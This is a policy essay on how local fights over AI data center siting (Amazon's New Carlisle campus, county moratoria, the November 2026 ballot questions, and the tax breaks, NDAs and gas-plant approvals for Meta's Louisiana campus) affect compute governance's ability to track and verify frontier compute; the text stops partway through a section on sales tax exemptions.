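# Local Fights over Data Center Sites and Their Effect on Compute Governance

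## How data centers are approved and why compute governance depends on them

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the power supply and cooling that keep them running. The largest now serve artificial intelligence (AI), and one campus can need as much electricity as a city. Across the United States, towns, counties and states are contesting where companies may build them. Opponents object to secret negotiations, tax breaks, power demand and water use.

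Every large AI model needs compute, the computing capacity of AI chips at one site or in total. Frontier compute means the largest concentrations of those chips, which companies use to train or run the most capable models. Compute governance is policy that steers AI development through the chips and data centers it needs. It requires some idea of where the large sites are, and outsiders get some of that information from local approval paperwork.

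### One campus, from site search to operation

Amazon's campus outside New Carlisle, Indiana, west of South Bend, shows how the paperwork accumulates. Amazon owns the chips there, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses them. According to *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's public directory of large data centers, the site held an estimated 818,000 H100-equivalents of compute in October 2026. (One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) Its IT power, which is the electricity drawn by computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead, was about 1,037 megawatts (MW).

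Early in 2023, Amazon began its search for a site by asking utilities where it could build data centers for AI. A subsidiary of American Electric Power (AEP) suggested farmland in a planned industrial district near New Carlisle. *At Amazon's biggest data center, everything is supersized for AI* (Weise and Metz, 2025) reports that more than a dozen Amazon employees had visited by the end of May.

At this stage a developer usually wants control of the land without a public purchase. It can pay for an option, a right to buy later, through a shell company, a legal entity that keeps the real buyer's name off the papers. In New Carlisle, a shell company called Razor5 paid the owners of a 640-acre parcel $1 million for the right to survey it, according to *Razor5 project could total $11 billion in investment, documents say* (2024), a story by the local public radio station WVPE. Contracts like this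 are private, and the public normally gets its first land record when the county files a deed. News reports conflict on the date of sale. WVPE reported in April 2024 that Razor5 had bought nothing yet, while Weise and Metz wrote that Amazon owned the land by early 2024.

Amazon was talking with officials at the same time. Its representatives first met county development staff in the spring of 2023, according to Mazurek's *Amazon company behind $11 billion St. Joseph County project, Gov. Holcomb announces*, about a year before any official told residents the company's name. Developers often ask officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal a project's details. One NDA, dated December 27, 2023, was mentioned a year later on the cover sheet of the City of South Bend's *Wastewater Services Agreement* (2024) with Amazon. In Schuylkill County, Pennsylvania, all three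 commissioners signed one for another Amazon project. Their chairman called it meaningless because anyone could file a request and force the release, according to Times News' *Schuylkill leaders signed NDA for Amazon center*. An NDA does not by itself override a state's public-records law, but residents have to know that there is something to request before they can use that law.

Meanwhile, the utility has to find out whether the grid can carry the new load in the hottest and coldest hours of the year. If it can't, the customer waits for new lines or power plants (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026, *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*). In New Carlisle, this process made the project's location, purpose and approximate size public six months before the company's name. PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, holds meetings where utilities present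 planned upgrades. A slide from October 31, 2023, in PJM's *AEP Supplemental Projects* (2023), listed an unnamed customer that wanted service for a "1500MW data center" in the New Carlisle area by December 2026.

By October 2024 the request had shrunk to 1,100 MW. PJM's *AEP Supplemental Projects* (2024) listed it as "Project Amazing", with two new electrical stations and an estimated total cost of about $185 million. Two more requests for the same area followed, also without a customer's name. The November edition of PJM's *AEP Supplemental Projects* (2024) listed one for 437 MW, and PJM's *AEP Supplemental Projects* (2025) listed one for 692 MW. The three add up to 2,229 MW, close to the 2.2 gigawatts that Weise and Metz reported for the whole campus, though the slides don't show that one customer made all three. Utilities post such slides ten days before a meeting and take comments for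 ten days after it. The discussion is about how to serve the customer, so it offers little to a neighbor who doesn't want the customer there.

State regulators get involved when a utility wants new rates or new power plants. In July 2024, Indiana Michigan Power, an AEP subsidiary, asked the state's utility commission to approve special terms for customers above 150 MW. The public version of *Direct Testimony of Benjamin Inskeep* (Inskeep, 2024), filed for the consumer group Citizens Action Coalition, reports that the utility expected 4,400 MW of new data center load by 2030, on top of an existing peak of about 2,800 MW. Details about individual customers were in a "highly confidential" attachment. The commission approved a negotiated version of the terms in February 2025, according to Utility Dive. According to the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Order of the Commission* (2026),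 Amazon and the City of South Bend joined a later case over the utility's plan for new power plants, in which the utility again asked the commission to protect confidential information. State law gave the commission 90 days to rule in that case, and a failure to rule would have counted as approval.

Residents usually have the most leverage over rezoning, because an elected body votes in public and can refuse. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, warns developers that notice and hearing requirements give opponents a chance to organize, and that appeals can follow an approval. By April 2024 the St. Joseph County Council had voted 8–1 to rezone almost 640 acres from agricultural to industrial use for what its agenda called "a new business-tech campus". The council and Amazon still had not confirmed who was behind it, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Indiana council votes to turn agricultural land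 into data center campus*. Rezoning can be much slower elsewhere. Maryland Tech Council's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026) allows 12 to 24 months for it, several more rounds for site plans, and then only one or two months for the building permit.

The public learned more about the project from the tax abatement process than from zoning. A tax abatement is a government's agreement to waive or reduce taxes on a project, and the county could not grant one without documents for its council. Those documents, which became public in April 2024, listed the $11 billion cost, the acreage of both parcels and an estimate of 400 full-time jobs, but still used the name Razor5. On April 25, Governor Eric Holcomb named Amazon as the company behind the project and announced more than $100 million in state incentives.

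Three county bodies then approved the local package on a single day in August. It halved real property taxes for ten years and gave computer equipment an 85 percent exemption for 35 years. The council vote was 7–2, according to DatacenterDynamics' *St. Joseph County leaders approve $11bn Amazon data center in Indiana*. Six of seven building shells were already going up along one road, as Hometown News Now's *Amazon gets final boost from tax abatement* noted, so a refusal would have affected the project's cost more than its location. The county's development director put Amazon's net savings at $1.9 billion, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Incentives approved for $11 billion Amazon data center project*. A year later, when almost twice as many buildings were planned, Weise and Metz put the county tax breaks at up to $4 billion.

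Environmental permits came later still. An air permit is government permission to run equipment that pollutes the air, such as backup generators or gas turbines. The Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of Public Meeting* (2024), from December, gave Amazon's address as Larrison Boulevard. One of PJM's two planned stations was called Larrison Drive, so anyone with both documents could link the unnamed grid customer to Amazon. The permit procedure is fairly open. The department's *Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment* (2026), which covered two additional generators, directed readers to copies in the town library and online and explained how to request a hearing. It also said that the department has no authority over zoning, odor or noise, though neighbors do complain about noise.

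Water records are scattered among several offices. In *Amazon Data Services, Inc. Wastewater Service Agreement*, Klosinski (2024) told South Bend's Board of Public Works before its vote that New Carlisle supplies water to Amazon's data centers and South Bend takes the wastewater, a mix of ordinary sewage and cooling water. The contract covers three data center sites and sets maximum flows of 2,800 and 2,600 gallons per minute at two points in the sewer system. It is stamped "Amazon Confidential", but it is in the city's public online archive. South Bend officials need Amazon's written consent before making public statements about it. For construction, Amazon applied to pump up to 2.2 million gallons of groundwater an hour for 730 days. Weise and Metz reported in 2025 that state officials were investigating whether the pumping had dried up neighbors' wells.

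Construction is hard to hide. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to February 9, 2024, eleven weeks before the governor's announcement, and counts seven buildings as operational from June 2025 because their roofs had been complete for more than five months. The chip count came from the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in an October 2025 interview that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that month that the Indiana chips belong to a cluster that also spans Mississippi and Pennsylvania, and that most of the chips were doing inference, which means running finished models. None of the approval records described here contains the chip count or these details about the cluster.

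### Who holds which powers

Local governments control zoning, site plans and building permits, and often water, sewers and property tax breaks. They can use these powers to impose a restriction, which here means any local rule that bans, pauses or limits data centers. A moratorium is a restriction that stops new approvals for a set time. Some localities also bargain for a community benefits agreement, a contract in which the developer promises money, services or certain conduct. Officials interviewed for the Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) saw these contracts as a supplement to ordinances, since a contract cannot fill a gap in the zoning code.

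States regulate utilities and most power plants, and their agencies issue many of the air and water permits, partly under authority that federal law delegates to them. States also decide how much authority local governments have. Preemption is when a higher government takes away a lower one's authority to decide something. West Virginia has used it to bar counties and municipalities from limiting data centers.

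Federal authority mostly covers matters surrounding a data center, such as electricity, air and water. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees interstate transmission and wholesale electricity markets, though not in most of Texas. Federal statutes set minimum rules for air and water, and federal agencies manage federal land. President Trump's July 2025 order aims to speed up federal permits for projects that need more than 100 MW of new power, but it does not override state or local land-use rules, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Congress could probably go further. Legis1's summary of a September 2026 Congressional Research Service report describes the power to regulate interstate commerce as a possible constitutional basis, but adds that no court has directly ruled on whether that power covers data centers.

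No federal agency approves a campus as a whole, so there is no single national file for New Carlisle or any similar site. Lawson and colleagues note that comprehensive consumption statistics are not available even for electricity.

### What compute governance needs from a site

The case for governing AI through hardware is that compute is easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy and hard to keep from anyone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make compute useful for governance. Large-scale AI work takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical, so a government can deny them to someone. Their capacity can be counted, and a few companies dominate key steps in making them.

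New Carlisle strongly supports the point about detection but gives less support to the one about counting. The paper describes computing power as easy to measure, report and verify, which may be true for someone inside the building who has the owner's cooperation. Epoch AI works from outside and has to infer when a building starts up from the state of its roof. A site is also a less natural unit to count when one cluster spans three states.

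Compute governance has three needs that matter for local disputes. One is tracking, which means knowing where large AI data centers are, how big they are, and who owns and uses them. For New Carlisle, local records slowly revealed the size, then the acreage and cost, then the owner. None of the local records described above identify Anthropic as the user.

Verification means checking that a developer or state keeps to an agreed rule about AI, including that it has no undeclared sites. A request for 1,100 MW from the grid is difficult to hide, so utility records may help to find an undeclared site. They help less with sites that generate their own power, and Lawson and colleagues cite an industry analysis in which such sites would account for a quarter of planned capacity. Utility records also cannot show whether chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, a distinction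 needed to verify a rule about training.

Site security means protecting a data center, and the models in it, from theft, sabotage and attack. Disclosure can weaken it. For example, PJM's slides list the circuit breakers at each station that feeds the campus and the connections to the customer's own equipment. This information is useful to transmission planners, but it might also help a saboteur.

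The people around New Carlisle wanted to know about their wells, their electricity bills, the noise, the wetland and the taxes. A national government that tracks AI would want to know how many chips there are, who uses them and what they are doing. These questions overlap on power, location and ownership, but it is unclear how often the facts that neighbors force into public view are the ones national policymakers need.

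## Local restrictions across the United States and their effect on where projects go

The St. Joseph County Council voted eight to one to rezone Amazon's land, but many local governments have since restricted data centers. By October 2026, governments in 445 American counties had adopted 603 restrictions, 534 of them in 2026. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, matched these restrictions to 2,191 data center projects to find out when local governments adopt restrictions and whether construction then stops.

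Birmingham, Alabama, is a fairly typical case. Residents and environmental advocates objected to a large planned data center, and in March 2026 the city council voted unanimously for a 180-day pause on applications for new data centers of 20 MW or more. The old rules still applied to two projects already in permitting, one of them an "AI Factory" planned by Nebius, a company that rents out computing power for AI.

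### How the study works

Miklian took the projects from two inventories, Server Country and Compute Atlas, and from federal environmental records and Epoch AI's directory. Miklian merged entries that described the same development, so a campus with several phases counts once. Miklian could locate 2,156 of the projects, which are in 703 counties. The restrictions come from Moratorium Nation, a public dataset whose compilers searched systematically between May and July 2026 for local policies. They flagged 234 of the 603 restrictions as still needing a check against the original source.

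The study records whether each American county adopted its first restriction in each month from January 2017 to October 2026. Counties drop out after they adopt one. Within each calendar month, Miklian compares counties where a developer had announced a project with counties that had no project on record. Comparing counties across different months would mostly reflect how common restrictions became everywhere in 2026.

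### When local governments act

Most of the 445 counties that adopted a restriction had no project on record at the time. No project was on record at all in 256 of them, and nine had projects recorded only afterward. Another 147 had one by the month of their first restriction, and in 33 the dates were unclear. Data Center Watch (2026), a project of the company 10a Labs that tracks opposition to data centers, lists several places that acted early in *Briefing 09/24/2026*. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring communities. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centers through 2031, citing its limited water supply.

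Still, a project makes a restriction more likely. About 27 percent of counties with a recorded project had adopted one, compared with 10 percent of other counties. The effect is largest in the first six months, starting with the month of the announcement, when a county's monthly chance of adopting its first restriction was 1.76 percentage points higher than the comparison group's. Over those six months, roughly one extra county in ten adopted a restriction. The increase fell to 0.38 points in the next six months, too small to distinguish from zero, and was 0.49 points after a year.

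This timing fits how developers work. In New Carlisle, Amazon had talked with officials for about a year before residents learned its name. Residents often get their first chance to object when a project is announced, and the council usually still has something to decide at that point. Opponents also object to the secrecy itself. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centers by stance, then grouped the opposing arguments. Contested siting and secrecy made up 34.2 percent of those arguments, second to the use of water, power and other resources at 42.8 percent.

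Miklian also argues that local news helps residents resist, but the evidence is mixed. Early coverage seems to help residents organize without reliably leading to restrictions. In counties with at least three local outlets, journalists had covered 60 percent of projects by the month the projects entered the record, compared with 40 percent in counties with fewer outlets. By then, residents had organized in 22 of the 95 counties with coverage and 9 of the 96 without. But counties with and without coverage went on to adopt restrictions at almost the same rate, 11 of 82 and 10 of 82.

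The study's abstract describes a strong tendency for restrictions to spread between neighboring counties. I would expect some spread, since a council can easily copy another's ordinance, but the statistical evidence is weak.

The estimated increase was 5.76 percentage points a month for a county next to a recent adopter, with an opposition group active in both. That estimate is based on five adoptions, and its 95 percent interval runs from -1.22 to 12.73.

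### Whether early restrictions stop construction

Miklian compared construction starts among the 898 data center projects with a known county and announcement month. In 110 cases, a government in the project's county adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement. By October 2026, builders had started work on 18 of those 110 projects (16 percent) and 370 of the other 788 (47 percent).

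Most of that 31-point gap comes from when the projects were announced and has little to do with the restrictions. Developers announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, so these had at most ten months to break ground, while many of the others had years. Rezoning alone can take 12 to 24 months in Maryland, and a project announced in spring 2026 might well not have started by October even in a county that welcomed it.

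When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their reported size, the gap shrank to 7.89 percentage points. The 95 percent interval runs from a 16.75-point reduction to a 1.99-point increase, so early restrictions may prevent anywhere from almost no construction starts to a fair number. Only 15 of the 110 projects have a full year of follow-up, so the estimate should improve with time.

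Other features of the data make it hard to read the gap as an effect of the restrictions:

- Miklian matched projects and restrictions by county, but a city's ordinance has no force outside the city. Independence, Missouri, exempted a Nebius project by name, and the study still counts that project as restricted. Without it, the estimated gap is 8.76 points, and the interval still includes zero.
- Developers cancelled 24 of the 110 projects. In ten of those cases the recorded cancellation came before the restriction, and in six it came in the same month. That leaves eight in which the restriction clearly came first.
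- The comparison group mixes counties that acted late with counties that never acted. It can't show that an early restriction works better than a late one, although Miklian draws that conclusion.

The comparison also misses projects that developers never propose because of a restriction, since the data include only announced projects. Deterring these proposals could be a restriction's largest effect.

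Miklian found that early restrictions mattered more where residents had not already organized, after expecting the reverse. In counties with recorded opposition before the vote, builders had started 17 of 71 projects, and the adjusted gap between these and unrestricted projects was 1.35 points. In counties with no recorded opposition, builders had started 1 of 39, and the gap was 20.16 points. The difference between the two gaps is statistically clear, with an interval of 6.67 to 31.12 points.

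Miklian's explanation is that residents often organize once a developer files for a permit, when a moratorium on new applications is too late to cover the project. Birmingham fits this explanation. Opposition may also form around the most serious projects, whose developers have the money and land to continue despite it. The four sources on protests and campaigns may also have missed opposition in some counties. Only one of the 39 projects started construction, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

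### The ballot questions of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in 39 jurisdictions across eight states decided 42 questions about data centers. Miklian found that the restrictive side won every one, with 60.1 to 88.3 percent of the vote and a median of 77.2 percent.

Voters approved 29 measures that restricted data centers or supported restricting them, and defeated 13 that would have permitted or endorsed development. Ten of the 42 measures were advisory, and only six were binding votes on a permission or a particular arrangement, including four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio. So the results mostly set rules for future projects.

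Party made little difference to support for restrictions. Of the 38 jurisdictions that Miklian could match to presidential results, 29 had voted Republican in 2024. The restrictive side won 79.7 percent of the vote in Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump had won 77.0 percent of the two-party vote, and 82.4 percent in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris had won 64.7 percent.

Questions usually reach the ballot in places where people already care about them, so these 39 places are not a random sample. But pro-development officials put some of the questions to voters, or at least worded them as invitations to endorse a project, and none of those passed. A developer that needs approval in a local referendum will probably lose.

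### How much has opposition blocked?

National totals differ by a factor of two or more, largely because the people counting use different definitions. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers the two years to March 2025, counts a project as blocked if local authorities deny it a permit or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition, and as delayed if opposition has disrupted its schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. Of the $64 billion, $18 billion was blocked and the rest was delayed.

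The totals then rose quickly. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, were blocked or delayed in the first quarter. The second-quarter figures were lower, at 45 projects and $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Those 45 were more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter.

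Heatmap, an energy and climate news outlet, counts only data center cancellations that follow sustained local opposition. It found two in 2023, six in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the value of projects cancelled in the first nine months of 2026 at $260 billion or more, about half of it in the third quarter. Developers had cancelled about half of the projects that met local opposition that year. An earlier Heatmap figure for this share, quoted in Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'*, was roughly 40 percent.

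Some figures for the third quarter are lower. Relae, which keeps a separate count, found 16 stopped projects (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives an estimate of $64 billion for that quarter, about half of Heatmap's.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Two years to March 2025 | Blocked or delayed | – | $64 billion |
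| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| TechSpot, citing Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Gizmodo, citing Heatmap | 2025 | Cancelled after opposition | At least 25 | – |
| Heatmap | January–September 2026 | Cancelled after opposition | – | At least $260 billion |
| Heatmap | July–September 2026 | Cancelled after opposition | – | About $130 billion |
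| McLaren | July–September 2026 | Halted | – | $64 billion |

Heatmap considers its total an undercount because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. The total also leaves out some projects stalled by statewide pauses. But protests do not always cause the cancellations that follow them. Data Center Watch warns that utility availability, economic incentives and market conditions also affect these projects. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites an estimate that up to 11 gigawatts of capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction that February, with power constraints and shortages of grid equipment among the causes.

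The dollar totals are also a poor guide to lost capacity. The largest blocked project in Data Center Watch's first report, a $14 billion campus that the developer Tract planned around Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, made up more than three quarters of the blocked total. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 and in August announced a similar project elsewhere in the Buckeye area, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats the new proposal as a distinct project, which is reasonable for measuring local disputes. But anyone using the same list to track compute would record a $14 billion loss, even though the campus had mostly moved to another site in the same area.

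### What this means for frontier compute

None of these counts lists frontier compute separately. Miklian's inventory covers data centers of all kinds, and the blocked projects in Data Center Watch's first report include a $100 million facility in Cascade Locks, Oregon. The 25 projects that Heatmap counted as cancelled in 2025 would have needed at least 4.7 GW, or about 190 MW each on average. New Carlisle's computing equipment alone draws more than five times that average.

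Miklian's regressions include project size, and larger projects were about as likely to have started as smaller ones. The study does not test whether restrictions affect large projects differently. Projects that reported no capacity were about 15 percentage points less likely to have started, so the proposals that are hardest to track by size are often the least likely to be built soon.

The largest campuses may be harder to stop because their developers can afford lawsuits and redesigns, and often have land and utility agreements before a council considers a moratorium. Birmingham and Independence both let Nebius continue while they barred later applicants. However, a campus that needs a gigawatt is difficult to hide and has fewer suitable alternative sites, which could make it easier to stop.

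In most fights over investment, a company gains bargaining power by threatening to build elsewhere, because officials want the jobs and taxes. Miklian points out that this threat is useless against residents who want the company to leave. But if the company does leave, it may build the same compute in another county. The study does not follow developers to their next site, so it can't show whether restrictions reduce the national total or only move compute from place to place.

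Three large disputes show how differently a local refusal can turn out.

In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted 4–1 against rezoning farmland for a data center campus of more than a gigawatt. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The board settled within weeks, allowing the project to proceed on the same site with some conditions changed. OpenAI and Oracle then announced that the campus would serve them, and in December state regulators approved the power contracts.

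Pima County, Arizona, agreed in June 2025 to sell and rezone land near Tucson for a data center campus called Project Blue, but the plan depended on Tucson annexing the site and supplying water. The city council unanimously refused in August. The vote kept the project off the city's water system, but the developer, Beale Infrastructure, stayed at the same site outside the city limits and switched to a design that needed far less water for cooling. State regulators approved the project's electricity agreement that December.

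QTS and Compass Datacenters planned the $24.7 billion Prince William Digital Gateway near a Civil War battlefield in Virginia. Data Center Watch listed it as delayed in March 2025, with at least three lawsuits pending. A judge had dismissed one challenge in October 2024, and the plaintiffs had appealed. Elected officials had approved the project's rezoning, but the county's circuit court voided it in August 2025 because the county had not given proper public notice of the hearing. An appeal followed. At the end of 2025, this was the only one of the three projects without valid zoning.

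## Tax breaks and undisclosed terms at Meta's Louisiana campus

In those three places, residents could fight a project before officials had decided on it. In Richland Parish, a farming county of about 20,000 people in Louisiana, Meta and the state had settled nearly all the terms before most residents knew about the project. Meta is building a campus there called Hyperion, which will hold its largest cluster for training AI models. The company announced it in December 2024 at $10 billion. In July 2026 it raised the commitment to more than $50 billion and the planned power for computing equipment to 5 gigawatts (GW), according to *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, a release from Louisiana Economic Development, the state agency that recruits businesses. That is about five times what New Carlisle's computing equipment draws.

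### How the deal came together

Riegel (2025), in *How Louisiana made the deal for a Meta data center*, reconstructed the talks from interviews with 12 participants. In January 2024, Entergy Louisiana, the state's largest utility, hosted half a dozen Meta executives in New Orleans. An Entergy executive then told the acting head of Louisiana Economic Development (LED) that the state could be a contender for a big project.

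Two Meta representatives met Governor Jeff Landry in early February. They were already interested in a state-owned site in Richland Parish, 1,440 acres of farmland that Louisiana had bought in 2006 hoping to attract a Toyota factory. But they said the project could not happen unless the state waived sales tax on servers and other equipment. The Speaker of the House and the acting head of Louisiana Economic Development were also in the room, but of the three officials, only Landry knew which company the representatives worked for.

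Louisiana had no such exemption, and its legislators could not take up tax exemptions in that spring's session, but they could pass rebates. The Speaker and the governor's revenue secretary rewrote a pending bill on rebates for rural broadband equipment so that it covered data centers. Its sponsor, Chris Turner, recalled the Speaker saying that he couldn't explain why. When the new version reached committee in mid-May, only one member seemed to notice the change. The bill passed the House 83–4 and the Senate 35–0, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Louisiana introduces data center tax breaks*, and Landry signed it in June. *Louisiana Democrats helped bring Meta to the state. Some regret their votes* (Mckendry, 2026) reported that some Democrats who voted for the bill have since said that they regret it or should have looked more closely.

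Legislators turned the rebate into a full exemption in a special session that November. The change took effect on December 4, the day Landry and Meta announced the campus.

Meta also wanted a break on property tax. The state's lawyer arranged a payment in lieu of taxes, in which a company makes agreed payments instead of the ordinary tax. The parish board that should have issued it was defunct, so a finance authority from the other side of northern Louisiana took its place. State law did not allow the land to be sold without public bidding, so Meta accepted a long lease and the state's promise to try to change the law. The company also asked for new zoning rules that would prevent a future parish government from disrupting its plans. Rezoning was one item on a confidential list of terms. In return, the state got job requirements tied to the property tax deal and a right to take back the land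 if Meta invested too little.

As in New Carlisle, the utility's paperwork became public before the company's name did. In early November 2024, Entergy asked regulators to approve three gas plants, at a cost of $3.2 billion, for an AI data center. Environmental groups first raised concerns in public at a hearing on November 20, when, according to Riegel, the deal was already done.

### Nondisclosure agreements across the state government

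Early in the 2024 session, Landry called his cabinet and leading legislators to his office and had LED's new secretary, Susan Bourgeois, hand out blank NDAs for everyone to sign. Turner later said he was nervous about the bill because the NDA kept its supporters from answering many questions.

On April 23, about three weeks before the rewritten bill reached committee, Governor Jeff Landry himself signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) with Laidley LLC, the shell company Meta used in the negotiations. WRKF's *Gov. Jeff Landry personally signed an NDA with Meta* (2026) sets out the terms. Confidential information included proposed terms, prices, and the existence of both the talks and the NDA, so the agreement kept secret even the fact that there were records to request. The governor's office could still release what public-records law required, but only if it tried to limit the release and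 sought a court order to block it.

The use of NDAs went well beyond Meta's project. Reporters from Type Investigations and the Gulf States Newsroom, a group of public radio stations, obtained the NDAs that officials had signed with LED. Type Investigations' *A muzzle on elected officials* (2026) reports that at least 50 public officials had signed one since Landry took office in early 2024. They included legislators, mayors, sheriffs and school superintendents, with at least one official for every parish. No elected official had signed one with LED in the previous governor's last four years. By August 2026 the reporters had found at least 54 NDAs, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026).

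These numbers cover all kinds of projects, including a steel mill and a golf tournament. They probably miss some of the people involved in Hyperion, because Meta also required everyone in those negotiations to sign its own NDA. Other officials signed NDAs with the utility, Entergy. State senator Jay Morris told Floodlight, in *'I haven't done anything wrong'*, that he was under one when he contacted a utility regulator before a key vote on Hyperion's gas plants. He said he had no conflict of interest under the law.

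Bourgeois gave several reasons for the NDAs. A publicly traded company may not be free to discuss a project before announcing it, and may not want competitors to know which region it is considering. A company talking to several states also doesn't want Louisiana to learn what Mississippi is offering. This secrecy helps the company, but Louisiana can't tell whether it is overpaying if it doesn't know the rival bids. Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, made this objection and traced the practice to Amazon's 2018 contest for a second headquarters.

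The case for protecting trade secrets is better, but Louisiana law already lets agencies withhold those. Bourgeois also said that without NDAs, LED's work "just doesn't happen". But West Feliciana Parish attracted a $10 billion data center even though its president refused to use NDAs. The parish posted the water and power agreements, the land appraisals and the signed contract on its website. Residents still worry about water, noise and tax breaks, but they can look up what the parish agreed to.

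When the reporters asked what residents could do about a project they weren't allowed to know about, Bourgeois said communities should zone against data centers in advance. Many of the counties in Miklian's study did that. Zoning in advance requires a parish to foresee an industry it may never have dealt with, and to keep its rules when the state wants them changed.

### The gas plants and the fight over Meta's projections

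Hyperion's power supply needed approval from the Louisiana Public Service Commission, whose five elected members regulate utilities. In 2025 the commission approved the first three gas plants. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Environmental groups move to block power supply*, Meta is to cover the plants' full annual revenue for 15 years, and opponents asked what other customers would owe after that. About a month after the approval, the public still could not see how much Meta would pay toward more than $3 billion of new electrical infrastructure, according to AP's *Louisiana's $3B power upgrade for Meta project raises questions* (2025).

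In a deal worth $27 billion, Meta sold 80 percent of the campus to the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and leased it back for four years. The Louisiana Public Service Commission declined to investigate, according to Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents opponents of the power plants, argues that households could end up paying for them if Meta leaves. The sale also makes the campus harder to track, because Meta uses it but owns only a fifth of it. The developer named in the first power case was Laidley.

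In December 2025 the commission voted 4–1 to speed up approval of power plants for large industrial customers. Entergy then applied to build seven more gas plants and three battery projects, this time to serve another Meta subsidiary, Evest LLC. Planned capacity had grown from roughly 2.6 GW to as much as 7.5 GW, according to figures cited at a hearing and reported in WWNO's *Judge sends Meta subpoena fight to full Public Service Commission* (2026). (The 5 GW in Meta's announcement counts only IT power.)

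On June 30, 2026, two groups opposing the application, the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists, subpoenaed Meta for records behind its projections of investment, jobs and electricity demand. On July 10, Melanie Verzwyvelt, the administrative law judge handling the case, ordered Meta to produce most of the records. Meta announced the expansion days later. In August, Verzwyvelt also refused to cancel the subpoena, according to the Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Judge Rejects Meta's Attempt to Dodge Accountability* (2026).

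Meta argued that it was a customer, not a party to the case, and that the commission could rule without the records. It called the records trade secrets whose release would cause "irreparable injury" in a highly competitive industry. Its lawyer added that the groups could test the application by questioning Entergy.

The groups replied that Entergy had in effect conceded that it "just took" Meta's figures, so questioning Entergy could not show how Meta had calculated them. Their lawyer, Susan Miller of Earthjustice, suggested that perhaps only two of the ten gas plants were justified, and said nobody could tell without the calculations. The Alliance's director told the commissioners that officials were defending the plants largely because of the promised jobs and investment, and that the commission should see the evidence for those promises.

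On August 12 the commission overruled the judge 3–1, with one member absent. WRKF's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (2026) describes a heated meeting in which the lone dissenter, Davante Lewis, accused the commission of bending its rules whenever that helped Entergy and Meta. The day before the vote, Hawkins's *Tracked changes* (2026) reported that an Entergy vice president had twice written or suggested changes to commissioners' motions.

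Meta's trade-secret argument is strongest for the electricity calculations, since a detailed demand forecast could show competitors how much compute the company expects to install and when. It is weaker for job numbers, which Meta had already published in summary. The order would have given records to the groups contesting the case, without requiring Meta to publish anything. The case already had a confidentiality tier that limited the most sensitive material to lawyers and expert witnesses who sign NDAs, though the two sides were arguing separately about whom it should exclude. The commission could have protected Meta's secrets and still let someone outside the two companies check the figures.

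Companies may also resist disclosure for reasons other than protecting trade secrets. In *Who's Afraid of Sunlight?*, Jensen and Thrall studied records requests about a Texas incentive fund and found that companies were more likely to challenge a request if they had renegotiated their deal. Utility cases are different enough that this is weak evidence of Meta's motives, but it is a reason not to accept every claim of commercial harm without evidence.

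Entergy estimates that its agreements with Meta will bring other customers about $2.65 billion in savings and other benefits over 20 years, according to Business Report's *Meta prevails as Louisiana regulators block disclosure of data center expansion records*. Opponents now have to contest that estimate without the expansion records. The commission plans to vote on the seven plants on December 16, 2026. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* that the groups have asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission adopted its fast-track process without telling the public.

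### What a sales tax exemption is worth

Sales tax matters so much for data centers because most of their capital spending goes to equipment. *The Compute Coalition*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, cites research that puts computing equipment at about 80 percent of that spending. Owners replace chips and servers every three to six years, and a sales tax would apply again each time.

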